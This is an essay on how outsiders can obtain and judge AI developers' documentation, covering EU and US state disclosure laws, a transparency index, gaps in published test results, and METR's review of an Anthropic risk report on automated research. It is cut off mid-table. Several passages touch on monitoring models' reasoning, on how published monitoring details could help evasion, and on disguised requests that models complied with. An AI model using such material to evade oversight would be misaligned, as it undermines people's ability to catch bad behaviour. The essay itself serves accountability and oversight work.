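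The nearest equivalent for AI is probably someone who knows how developers train and test language models and has studied the risk in question, such as an evaluator from another laboratory or a public institute. For a claim about biological weapons, the reader would also need to know biology. Few people know both fields well, so the stranger may have to be a small team.

The documents don't need to explain what such a person would have learned anywhere, such as what a confidence interval is or how further training can change a model. They do need to explain anything people learn only by working at the company, such as the names of its internal test sets, its unwritten grading habits or why it set a threshold where it did. Words the whole field uses, like "refusal", "harmful" and "deception", are the hardest to handle because an outsider will think they already understand them. Anthropic's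 system card for Mythos 5.1 measured deception in more than one way, so it is safer to define such words every time.

The old banking test in SR 11-7 was whether documentation let strangers understand how a model operates. Even perfect documentation could not fully meet that test for a large language model, because its developers can't explain how it operates at the level of the weights. They can still record its known limitations and the assumptions behind their conclusions. The auditors' test is easier to apply to these models because it concerns work that people did and could have written down.

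A maintainer is another kind of stranger. The hospital engineer may know a lot about software but little about evaluating models, and mainly needs to know what the system can't do and what might break it. SR 11-7's phrase "parties unfamiliar with a model" is broad enough to include this engineer, but it assumes no particular knowledge, so a writer can't tell from it where to stop explaining. The 2011 guidance partly addressed this problem by recommending that each validation report begin with a clear summary of the model's purpose, results and main limitations, and leave the detail for specialists.

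A developer can also test its documents before relying on them. It could give the file to someone outside the team, ask them to write down what the team did, what it found and why it reached its conclusion, and compare that account with the team's own. Asking whether the file is clear would not work as well, since readers can overrate their own understanding.

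## Obtaining the documents

Even well-kept documentation is useful to outsiders only if they can get access to it. Developers publish some documents, share others under contract, and show some only to regulators that ask. An outsider therefore has to find out which documents exist and what right they have to see them.

### Who can see what

The public gets model cards, system cards, safety policies and, from some developers, risk reports. Competitors and people who want to misuse the model can read these too, and developers write them with that in mind.

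Companies that build on a model also get technical manuals and whatever their contract provides. A large bank may be able to negotiate for test results that a small firm would not get.

Regulators can often demand much more, but they usually have to ask for it. A regulator with few staff may not request a file until something has gone wrong, so the file may sit unread for years.

Depending on the terms, evaluators who sign a confidentiality agreement may get unpublished results or a version of the model without its usual safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers typically write a separate contract for each evaluator, that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can strongly influence what the evaluator examines and publishes.

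Readers with more access don't always know everything that other readers know. A regulator may receive a description of the training data that no evaluator has seen, while an evaluator who talks to the engineers may learn things that nobody wrote down for the regulator.

### European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate documentation duties for high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 11 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to write a technical file before the system goes on the market, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the file must contain. Hogan Lovells' *Technical documentation obligations for AI providers* summarises the list as the development process, design choices and assumptions, training data, tests, human oversight,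 and the risks and changes over the system's life. Authorities can demand this file and, in some cases, the training data and source code. Customers get instructions for use instead.

Providers don't have to produce the file yet. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. According to VdA, a law firm, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. The regulation's preamble gives late technical standards and delays in setting up the national bodies that will check compliance as the reasons. Those are fair reasons to delay the checks, but some records may be lost as a result. A provider that starts its file in late 2027 for a system it designed in 2025 will have to reconstruct many of the reasons for its design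 from memory.

The rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, have applied since 2 August 2025. Under Article 53, the developer must produce:

- a technical file, which it must give on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models
- documentation for companies that build the model into their own systems, or intend to
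- a public summary of the content it used for training

The technical file is the most detailed of these. Prighter's *Annex XI* sets out that it must include the key design choices with "the rationale and assumptions made". This is close to what Naur thought programmers keep in their heads. The file must also cover the training data, computing power and energy used. The required detail depends on the model's size and risk, so two developers could both comply with files that differ greatly in detail.

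The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists what an AI model's developer must give companies that build on it. The list includes the model's architecture and its number of parameters (roughly, the number of weights), which many developers don't publish. It doesn't include test results, although the documentation as a whole must give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and can't do. The developer can also protect trade secrets. An engineer at a hospital building on the model could therefore have a right to know how large it is, but not how often it failed a test of medical advice.

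The EU's code of practice includes a Model Documentation Form that combines the technical file with the documentation for companies building on the model. Each item is marked for the AI Office, national authorities, those companies, or some combination. Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories promise to give companies building on the model further necessary information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances, and to keep each version of the form until ten years after the model's release.

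The Commission gained the power to enforce Article 53 on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus kept that date and, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports, expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. The AI Office can now demand the documentation, test the model and seek a fine if the developer refuses or supplies misleading documents. Developers that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make its documentation comply.

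### California, New York and Illinois

As of December 2026, California's SB 53 is the only one of these three states' laws on frontier developers in force. All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and their main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident, such as an attack with a biological weapon, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. With each new model, developers must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card, summarising their assessments of these risks and the results. They must send the state's emergency office a confidential summary of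 the risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months. These requirements don't cover ordinary failures, such as bad medical advice to one patient.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state rewrote it in early 2026 to match California's law, after the governor objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York dropped an audit requirement during months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry.

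The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers don't have to publish a framework or undergo an annual audit until 2028. The other two states have no equivalent audit requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The developer hires and pays an independent auditor, but can't make the payment depend on the result, and neither can have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer published. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, including with its own framework, and on the strength of its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a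 summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

The auditor may therefore see passages that the state does not. The auditor has no duty to judge whether the framework is good, so a developer could pass the audit by following a weak one.

Illinois also allows the developer to stop auditors from taking notes or copying documents, and to make them read everything on its premises. These limits protect secrets, but an auditor who leaves with no notes can't keep the kind of file that AS 1215 requires. The developer could solve this by keeping the auditor's working papers in a locked room on site, where a later reviewer could read them, but the act doesn't require it.

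The table compares the duties in the EU and the three states.

| Law and status in December 2026 | What the developer must write | Who can see more than the public | How long it must keep records | What it may withhold | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems: from December 2027 or August 2028 | Technical file; instructions for use | Authorities, on request | Technical file: 10 years after release | Customers and the public don't get the file | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
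| EU, general-purpose models: in force | Technical file; documentation for companies building on the model; public training summary | AI Office and national authorities, on request; companies building on the model | 10 years after release, under the code of practice | Trade secrets, from companies and the public | As above |
| California SB 53: in force | Framework; transparency report; internal-use summaries | State emergency office receives the internal-use summaries | Redacted passages: 5 years | Trade secrets; details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything other laws protect | $1 million per violation |
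| New York RAISE Act: from January 2027 | As in California | State financial services department receives the internal-use summaries | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |
| Illinois SB 315: from January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | As in California, plus the auditor's report | Auditor sees unredacted material; state emergency agency receives the internal-use summaries | Redacted passages: 5 years. Audit report: while the model is deployed, plus 5 years | As in California | As in New York |

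For a large company, the EU's fines can be much larger than California's. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in the EU. A $1 million fine in California would be about 0.005% of its turnover, so the prospect of bad publicity probably matters more there than the fine.

The state laws also make it easier to omit something than to redact it. A developer that removes a passage from a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. But the laws require only summaries of risk assessments. If a developer leaves an awkward detail out of a summary, the redaction rules don't require it to explain the omission or keep the detail. All three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should prevent the worst omissions,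 but they exempt reasonable statements made in good faith.

None of the three laws gives the state an express right to read redacted passages. An early New York State Assembly bill would have let the attorney general see the full safety protocol on request, but the amended act has no such provision. State attorneys general may still be able to obtain the text through their general investigative powers.

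More audit rules may follow. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that California passed laws in 2026 to register AI auditors and develop standards for them, while Virginia ordered a study of licensing. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would require large developers to hire federally licensed auditors.

### One fact about training data, as four readers see it

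Suppose a developer removes research on dangerous viruses from its training data so that the model will contain less information about them, and bases its safety argument partly on this filter. The rules applied to this example are real.

A member of the public might find nothing about the filter. The system card may describe the training data in a sentence or two, as the one for Mythos 5.1 does. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* asks for more, including the main kinds of source, the names of large public datasets and the websites that supplied the most material. It aims partly to help copyright holders enforce their rights. The template mostly covers what went into the model, so someone could read a whole summary without learning that the developer removed virus research. A California law also requires developers of generative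 AI to post information about their training data.

In the EU, a company building on the model should be told the type and origin of the data and how it was cleaned and filtered. The company may then be able to explain why the model is poor at virology and warn a hospital against using it to answer questions about infections, but the company still can't tell how well the filter worked.

The AI Office can ask about the amount and scope of the data, how the developer obtained and selected it, and how the developer looked for unsuitable sources. From the answers, the Office could learn what the developer's filter was meant to catch and roughly how much it removed. The Office can also ask follow-up questions, but it would still be relying on the developer's description.

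An evaluator has no general right to any of this, but a good enough agreement could let them run the filter themselves or read a random sample of the biology papers it let through. If 6 of 300 sampled papers were about dangerous viruses, that would suggest about 2% of all the biology papers that passed the filter were too. An auditor in Illinois could ask for the same access if the developer's framework relied on the filter, because the audit covers whether the developer follows its framework.

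Only the evaluator and the auditor could check the claim against the data. A longer description would mainly help the AI Office decide what to ask next.

### Reasons for secrecy, and replies

Developers object to wider access partly because of trade secrets. A competitor that learned how a company chose its data could save a lot of time and money. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential, but points out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, possible buyers and testing laboratories under controlled conditions. This seems a good argument for giving auditors access, but it doesn't show that developers should publish the same details.

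Security and misuse are stronger reasons to withhold documents. An exact account of how a company monitors its models would help someone evade the monitoring, and disguised requests that worked are just as risky to publish. But these risks mostly justify withholding methods and examples. A developer can report that a model complied with 8 of 100 disguised requests without publishing the requests.

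Some developers may also fear embarrassment or lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues expect developers to worry that evaluators working inside the company will discover improprieties, and they discuss how to handle cases where the law compels an evaluator to disclose what they saw. A company that trained on books without permission, for example, has a reason to describe its training data vaguely, whether or not competitors would learn anything from a fuller description. The three state laws don't list fear of a lawsuit as a ground for redaction, but the same facts might also qualify as trade secrets, and an outsider who sees only the redaction can't tell which concern prompted it.

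The usual compromise is tiered access, in which more trusted readers see more under stricter controls. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a version in which a few members of an audit team would read the most sensitive material on site under a restrictive confidentiality agreement. The company's board and sometimes regulators would get the full report, while the public would get a summary or redacted version. The paper also suggests having an AI system summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share at all. That would help only if the auditors had good reason to trust the AI system and could confirm that it had received the right files.

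Charnock and colleagues would put more of the burden on the developer, which would have to grant evaluators' requests or give a specific reason for refusing. The developer could protect itself by supervising the evaluators, limiting what they take away, and barring them by contract from joining a competitor for a time. It could redact sensitive information from the published report, but not findings it merely disliked, and the evaluators would state whether any redaction was material to their conclusions.

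Illinois should have required that last statement. It would barely burden the developer and would reveal no secrets, and readers would learn from it whether the missing passages matter. They would still have to trust the evaluators, who may depend on the developer for future access or income, but that is better than trusting the developer alone.

Tiered access helps people outside the privileged tiers much less, such as volunteer reviewers and small firms that adapt downloaded models. The EU's AI Act exempts many freely available open models from the duties to write a technical file and to document the model for other companies, unless the model poses what the act calls systemic risk. A small firm can therefore have all of a model's weights but no right to any document about it except the public summary of its training data.

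## Finding what model cards and system cards leave out

Outsiders with no right to a developer's confidential files have to work from what it publishes. They can judge what a system card contains more easily than they can notice what it omits, because 200 pages of test results look complete and the developer chose the headings. Reviewers therefore need a list of questions from a source other than the developer.

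### Where the formats came from

Gebru and colleagues proposed the first of these formats in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). Electronic components come with a sheet that describes how they behave and what they are for, but the datasets used to train AI models had nothing similar. A datasheet explains why and how the data was collected, what it contains and which uses suit it. An engineer could then decide whether an unfamiliar dataset was right for a task before training a model on it.

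Mitchell and colleagues did much the same for trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Their card let someone choosing a model see how well it worked for different groups of people. One example card gave separate error rates by age and gender for a model that detects smiles in photographs.

Both formats work best for something with a definite use. A large language model has no fixed list of uses, and people normally use it as part of a larger system. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published a system card that described the risks it had found and what it had done about them. Other leading developers now publish documents under the same name. People usually read a system card to judge whether the developer was right to release the system, which requires different information from choosing a smile detector.

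### Taking an inventory

Before opening the document, a reviewer should write down their questions and decide what would count as an answer to each. Otherwise they can easily mistake a fluent paragraph about training data for an answer to their question about it. A reviewer can start with the 100 questions about a developer and its main model in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), each of which has a definition and an example of an adequate answer. To examine one particular claim, they can add the more detailed questions from the reviewability checklist.

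The reviewer then marks each question as answered, partly answered or unanswered, and records where the answer is. Mowshowitz's review of the card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 follows the card's section numbers and quotes some of its results, so it provides enough material for a short example.

| Question | Mark | Where | What Anthropic provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| What data did Anthropic train the model on? | Partly answered | Section 1 | Much the same summary as in earlier cards, which named only broad kinds of source |
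| How much did the model help teams with difficult biology work? | Answered | Section 2.2 | An estimate that matching the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model |
| What result would have crossed the next biology threshold? | Unanswered | Section 2.2 | No clear figure, according to Mowshowitz |
| Which outside organisations tested the model? | Answered | Sections 2.3.6 and 6.5.7 | METR and the UK AI Security Institute |

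The two biology questions show why the list has to come first. In one scenario in Section 2.2, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same in another. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A reader can read these figures without noticing that none of them shows how high the scores would have to be for Anthropic to decide differently. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but still asked for that number.

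The answer about outside testers also contains less information than it appears to. A fuller inventory would add rows for how long each organisation had to test, what access it got and whether it could publish freely.

"Partly answered" is the most useful mark, provided the reviewer notes what is missing. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article about the earlier models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, lists in one line the parameter count, architecture, and training data and methods as undisclosed. That is a fair warning for a general reader, but a reviewer would want to separate the parameter count from the training data. Outsiders have nothing to work with on the parameter count, whereas Anthropic's next card at least named some kinds of training data source, which gave them something to ask about.

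Sometimes the answer is in another document. In its *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI describes its approach to safety for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as in two earlier cards, so the reviewer has to read both and work out what differs. The inventory should also record the date of each card's version, because cards can change after publication. Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and corrected it two days later. Among other errors, the first version had labelled several figures about Fable as "Mythos" and given the wrong effort setting for the model's best result on one test. OpenAI publishes the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) as web pages with a change log, so it is safest to save a copy.

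A reviewer can start by skimming the contents list. In OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, the section on data and training takes up about a page, while the one on monitorability, meaning how well people can detect bad behaviour by reading a model's reasoning, runs from page 43 to page 71. Page counts don't measure quality, but they do show that a reviewer interested in training data will soon need another source.

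A question may go unanswered because the developer never ran the test, kept the result secret, or recorded it only for regulators. Winecoff and Bogen distinguish documentation from transparency because a company can keep complete internal records and publish little of them. The reviewer can't tell from the inventory which explanation is right, but can use it to ask the developer specific questions. A developer that has never run a test will find it harder to be vague in answering a direct question than in a document it planned itself.

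### Thirteen companies and a hundred questions

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the same exercise on a large scale. Researchers at Stanford and other universities first published it in 2023. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release. The other 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

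The team contacted 23 companies. Seven agreed to prepare a report answering all 100 questions. They had four weeks, and could request up to two more. The team wrote the reports for another six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, from public documents. Most of the rest declined. The reasons companies gave included being too busy to prepare a report and believing that this sort of transparency did not suit a company selling to businesses.

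Two members of the team scored every answer separately and agreed on 89.4% of them, then settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company could respond to its draft scores. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on about 19 indicators, and scores rose by nearly 10 points.

This process also produced some evidence on how reliable such inventories are. For the six companies that sent no report, the team searched by hand and also had an AI agent search the same kinds of source. For each company, the agent found relevant information that the team had missed on an average of 13 indicators, and missed information that the team had found on an average of 8. The agent was better at gathering scattered facts about a product's use, and worse at questions that required reading a few long documents closely. It also returned material that only an expert could recognise as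 irrelevant.

The people in this comparison had designed the questions and had more practice answering them than almost anyone. If they overlooked this much, a single reviewer's "unanswered" should count as provisional. A second reader or an AI search can catch mistakes with little effort, and scores rose after companies replied, which suggests that sending the developer a draft is worth the delay.

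The average score was 40.7 out of 100. IBM scored highest with 95, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. All three sell mainly to other businesses. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. Midjourney and xAI tied for last with 14. The table gives some of the average scores by subject.

| Subject | Average score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% | Eight companies scored nothing at all |
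| Usage data | 25% | No company gave detailed figures for how much people use its main model |
| Computing power | 26% | Only IBM and Writer gave the amount used in the final training run |
| Acquisition of training data | 31% | Only IBM named its sources of licensed data |
| Risks | 32% | Four companies published results of risk tests at release |
| Release | 69% | All 13 published a change log and terms of use |
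| Safeguards for companies and users downstream | 75% | Seven companies earned every point |

Companies tend to publish what customers or lawyers want. Test results help sell a model, and terms of use help a company defend itself in court, while a list of training data might help the other side in a copyright case. But Wan and colleagues point out that such pressures can't explain the huge differences between companies. IBM earned every point for disclosing what went into its model, including its cost of about $10 million. That shows a company can answer all the questions about what goes into a model, though a developer competing to build the world's most capable model has more to lose from answering some of them.

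Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee good documentation either. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all let people download their main models, yet they ranked in the bottom half.

A company's scores in individual categories matter more to a reviewer than its total. The index gives a question about the water used in training the same weight as one about whether the developer tested for dangerous abilities. A reviewer who saw only OpenAI's total of 35 wouldn't know that it earned 80% of the points for describing its model's safeguards and 60% for risks, but none for computing power or basic information about the model. A company could also earn a point without the public learning the fact in question, either by explaining that it lacked the information and naming the supplier that had it or, generally, by making clear that a contract kept it from disclosing the information.

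### How much of the fall is real

The average was 58 in 2024, so on the face of it companies became much less open in a year. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the announcement of the results by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, draws the same conclusion.

The two years' scores are hard to compare because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The team added 55 new ones and rewrote, split or merged others to make the remaining 36. It also deliberately made some indicators stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for describing its model's abilities in terms as broad as "text generation", but the new version requires a list of the abilities that the company specifically trained for. As a result, a company could have lost points even if it published the same information in both years.

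The set of companies scored also changed. The four new ones (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

Participation also fell. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's summary of its own index, reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. In 2024, many companies had used these reports to publish information for the first time, which accounted for much of that year's improvement. Mistral prepared its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell by 37 points. Some of that drop probably reflects less effort spent on reporting rather than less openness, although Anthropic also stopped preparing its own report and fell by only 5 points.

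There is still good evidence that some companies became less open. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but none of them in 2025, and changed questions can't explain that. Meta submitted a report in both years, so refusing to take part doesn't explain its lower score, although stricter questions may explain some of the drop. The evidence that scores were low in 2025 is stronger than the evidence for how far they fell.

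The 2025 edition appears to be the latest. It covers models that their developers have since replaced, such as Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, and it predates most of the legal duties to disclose. Wan and colleagues expected the European Union's public summaries of training data to improve scores on the weakest subject, and a new edition could show whether they have.

### Missing details in test results

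The index covers large companies, but most published models come from smaller developers, who upload them to sites such as Hugging Face with a model card attached. Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 of these cards. Developers most often filled in the section on training, and most often left out environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. Except perhaps for environmental impact, these are the sections an outsider would need most. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor cards or none, and weekly downloads of those models then tended to rise moderately. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because the number and kinds of models on Hugging Face have changed so much.

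Even a filled-in evaluation section may not help much. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (standard tests) and checked what information came with each result. Their tool takes results from existing public collections, matches different names for the same model or benchmark, and flags missing details.

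To repeat a test on a language model, an outsider needs settings such as the wording of the prompt, the maximum length of a reply and the "temperature", which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they examined lacked at least one of the minimum details needed to repeat the test, counting each combination of model, benchmark and scoring method once. Where outsiders and developers had both reported on the same thing, outsiders had provided 16.6% of these details and developers had provided none.

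The documentation of the benchmarks themselves was little better. For the median benchmark, only 10.7% of the information the researchers looked for was available. The information they sought could include what the test is supposed to measure and whether the questions might have leaked into training data. The index shows similar gaps in a much smaller sample. Of the 13 companies, 12 published results on their models' abilities, but only IBM and AI21 Labs published the code and prompts needed to reproduce them. None disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so a reader can't tell how much of a high score comes from having seen the answers.

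These missing details can change how a reader should interpret a score. Reuel and colleagues found that when several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. So when two system cards give scores a few points apart on the same benchmark, the difference may come from the settings rather than the models. Readers usually have no second score that would reveal this, because for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, the researchers found a result from only one party.

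Benchmark names can also leave out details needed to interpret a score. Reuel and colleagues trace the statement "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to the advanced questions in a particular 500-problem version of the test, as reported by one organisation. Another developer's score "on MATH" might cover other problems. In an inventory, a reviewer should therefore mark a question such as "How well does the model do at mathematics?" as "partly answered" at best until they know which version, part and scoring rule the developer used.

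The tool behind these figures depends on public collections that volunteers contribute to, and those collections can omit details from the original documents. A developer might, for example, have explained its prompt in a PDF that nobody copied into the database. The 96.5% is therefore a good measure of what someone comparing published scores can readily find, but it probably overestimates what developers never disclosed.

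### Why a complete card may still not help

Readers need to be able to find information, understand it and use it, but the transparency index and a count of empty sections only measure whether the information is there.

There is little evidence on which documentation formats work. Only eight of the 37 schemes that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed came with evidence from practical use. Most of the formats that people now recommend or require began as reasonable guesses about what readers would want.

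Two studies observed people using the documents. Boyd (2021) gave 23 machine learning engineers a deliberately troublesome dataset and asked them to think aloud while using it to solve a problem. Eleven of them also had a datasheet, which they opened without being required to. They raised ethical concerns earlier and more often than the other twelve. The datasheet changed what the engineers noticed, which is encouraging, but they were experts with a short document and a specific task.

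Crisan and colleagues (2022) studied less expert readers. They showed ordinary model cards and interactive ones to 30 people, including analysts who used models at work but had no formal training in machine learning. An interactive card lets the reader explore the documentation and try the model. They concluded that ordinary cards mainly suit specialists, and that analysts need more guidance and careful design. Trying the model plausibly helps because an analyst who can't interpret an error rate can still type in ten sentences from their own work and see what happens. Neither study tested readers of a system card hundreds of pages long.

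Winecoff and Bogen argue that no single document can serve every reader equally well. Technical reports of more than 50 dense pages are valuable to AI researchers but hard for most other people to read, and a document written to satisfy a regulator may give little practical help to a company using the model. For example, a system card might cover biological weapons and deception thoroughly enough for a safety reviewer to consider it nearly complete, yet give the hospital engineer almost none of the information they need, such as whether the model confuses milligrams with micrograms in a patient's notes.

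Reuel and colleagues also found, in interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, that some information was essential to one kind of reader and merely useful to another. Their tool therefore displays the same records in two ways, one for researchers and one for people working on policy. This seems better than writing two separate documents, which could end up contradicting each other, but it doesn't help when the records lack what a reader needs.

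Winecoff and Bogen found that the people who write the documents often lack time, resources and incentives for the work, that communication between teams is poor, and that documentation fits badly into their daily routine. An engineer who has to complete a card the week before a release will probably copy what is easy to copy. Many gaps in an inventory may exist for these reasons. A reviewer who assumes concealment from the start will misread them and may damage the relationship needed to get answers.

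### Standard templates and box-ticking

A standard template would make the inventory much easier. If every system card had the same headings, an omission would leave a blank section, and reviewers could compare developers without translating between their terms. Small developers would not have to invent a format, and any developer would find it harder to drop an awkward subject from one release to the next. Software could also collect the answers, as Reuel and colleagues have started to do for test results.

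The usual objection to templates is that people fill them in just to finish them. Reuel and colleagues complain that checklists take a lot of effort, make teams repeat work they have done for other documents, and leave the results in separate files that nobody can compare. They also say that developers have historically not adopted this kind of documentation widely. The old indicator that asked for a description of the model's abilities had a related problem, because a company could earn a point by answering "text generation", which told the reader nothing.

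Stricter wording can help, and the transparency index adopted it in 2025. As a result, nobody can say exactly how much companies changed between 2024 and 2025. Any long-running template will have to choose between keeping its questions, which developers learn to satisfy with little effort, and changing them, which breaks the comparison with earlier years. A sensible compromise would be to keep a small core of questions unchanged for a decade and revise the others freely.

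Reuel and colleagues try to avoid the burden by having software fill in most of the record from existing documents and by accepting records with gaps. This should produce far more records than another form would. But the software can only collect what somebody has published. Published documents rarely record decisions made during the work, such as what a team committed to before a test or changed halfway through it, so the researchers deliberately left most of these decisions out of their main fields. They would handle these decisions through separate systems, such as public registration of a test's design before the test begins.

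That division of labour is practical, but it misses some of the most important omissions. In the invented refusal test that began with a 98% score, the team dropped 40 awkward requests after seeing the replies. If a template had included a box for the number of requests, the team would have correctly entered 500, and no software searching public documents could have found the other 40. The template would need a direct question about what the team removed and when, and a reviewer would still have to decide whether to believe the answer.

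## Judging whether the documents support the developer's claims

A developer can answer every question on a reviewer's list and still draw a conclusion that its answers don't support. Risk reports are the best place to look for this problem because they present an argument as well as results. METR has reviewed three such arguments from Anthropic, in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026. Each time it also saw material that the public did not, so its reviews help show what readers can work out from published documents and what only the developer can tell them.

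### Three ratings for each claim

METR starts by breaking the developer's argument into claims, including the intermediate steps as well as the conclusion. It then rates each claim on three things:

- adequacy of information: whether the developer explains its evidence clearly, or leaves ambiguities it could easily resolve by sharing more
- analytical rigour: whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether the developer is realistic about the strength of its evidence
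- agreement: whether METR believes the claim, given the evidence in the developer's report and from anywhere else

Information and rigour can each be "sufficient" or have "significant" or "critical" issues. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't overturn the report's main conclusion. A critical issue would make METR reject that conclusion.

Keeping the ratings separate is useful because a reviewer can believe a conclusion that the developer has failed to support. This happened in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The section concerns the danger that AI models will do research by themselves and so advance fields such as weapons, or AI itself, faster than the world can cope with. Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that the risk of such a catastrophe was very low for Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable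 model, and for its weaker models. The table gives the ratings from the updated version of the review.

| Anthropic's claim | Rigour | Information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate research in key fields, and is not very close to doing so | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
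| The risk of catastrophe is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| It would still be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not rated | Agree |
| If Anthropic became less confident, it would need to write a fuller report | Sufficient | Not rated | Agree |

METR was uncertain about the second claim because a model could speed up research enormously without fully automating it. If models wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people only chose the overall direction, research would not be fully automated, but progress might still become dangerously fast.

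The first claim also rests on a hidden assumption that models would learn to automate AI research before other fields. Anthropic therefore looked mainly at AI research and treated it as an early warning for the rest. METR thought the assumption was probably right but wanted an argument for it, such as a comparison of models with experts in each field. Anthropic's test would miss a model that was mediocre at AI research but excellent at finding weaknesses in software. Anyone who read the published report closely could have raised these two objections, since neither depends on secret information.

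### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic could once use tests to show that its models couldn't do a researcher's job, but by the time of Opus 4.6 the tests were mostly no longer useful for this. Anthropic reported that the model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set. On another set it scored 0.613, when a score below 0.6 would have led the company to rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. It solved an average of about 21 of the 45 hardest problems in a public programming test. The company's graphs seemed to show steady progress, but it had little confidence in them.

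That left a survey as the main evidence. Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model, given better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The question was useful because a model that can't do a junior researcher's job can't automate all of the company's research either, so a reliable "no" would have ruled out full automation. Participants also gave specific reasons for doubt, for example that the model couldn't manage its own work on a vague, week-long task and lacked enough knowledge of the organisation to set priorities.

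Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants thought the model met the threshold. At first, however, only 11 gave the lowest answer. Three others said the model would probably reach the threshold within three months, and two thought it already met it. Anthropic sent these five direct messages and later explained that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

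In its March review of a related Anthropic report, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. Anthropic later told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but someone who misunderstood a question hasn't answered "no" to it. METR proposed a more accurate summary, in which one participant did not directly answer and the other fifteen, after the follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

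The way Anthropic checked the answers matters more than the loss of one answer out of 16, which makes little difference to the numbers. Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied a high risk. If two of the other eleven had misread the question in a way that made the risk seem lower, nobody would have found out. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

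The questionnaire's wording may also have influenced people's answers. Its title referred to "ASL 4", Anthropic's name for a stricter level of safeguards, and staff read in the first line that the survey was one of the main inputs on whether to rule that level in or out. The most important question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

METR's original review contained nine objections to Anthropic's argument. This table shows what METR needed in order to find each one.

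| Objection | Severity | What METR needed to find it |
|---|---|---|
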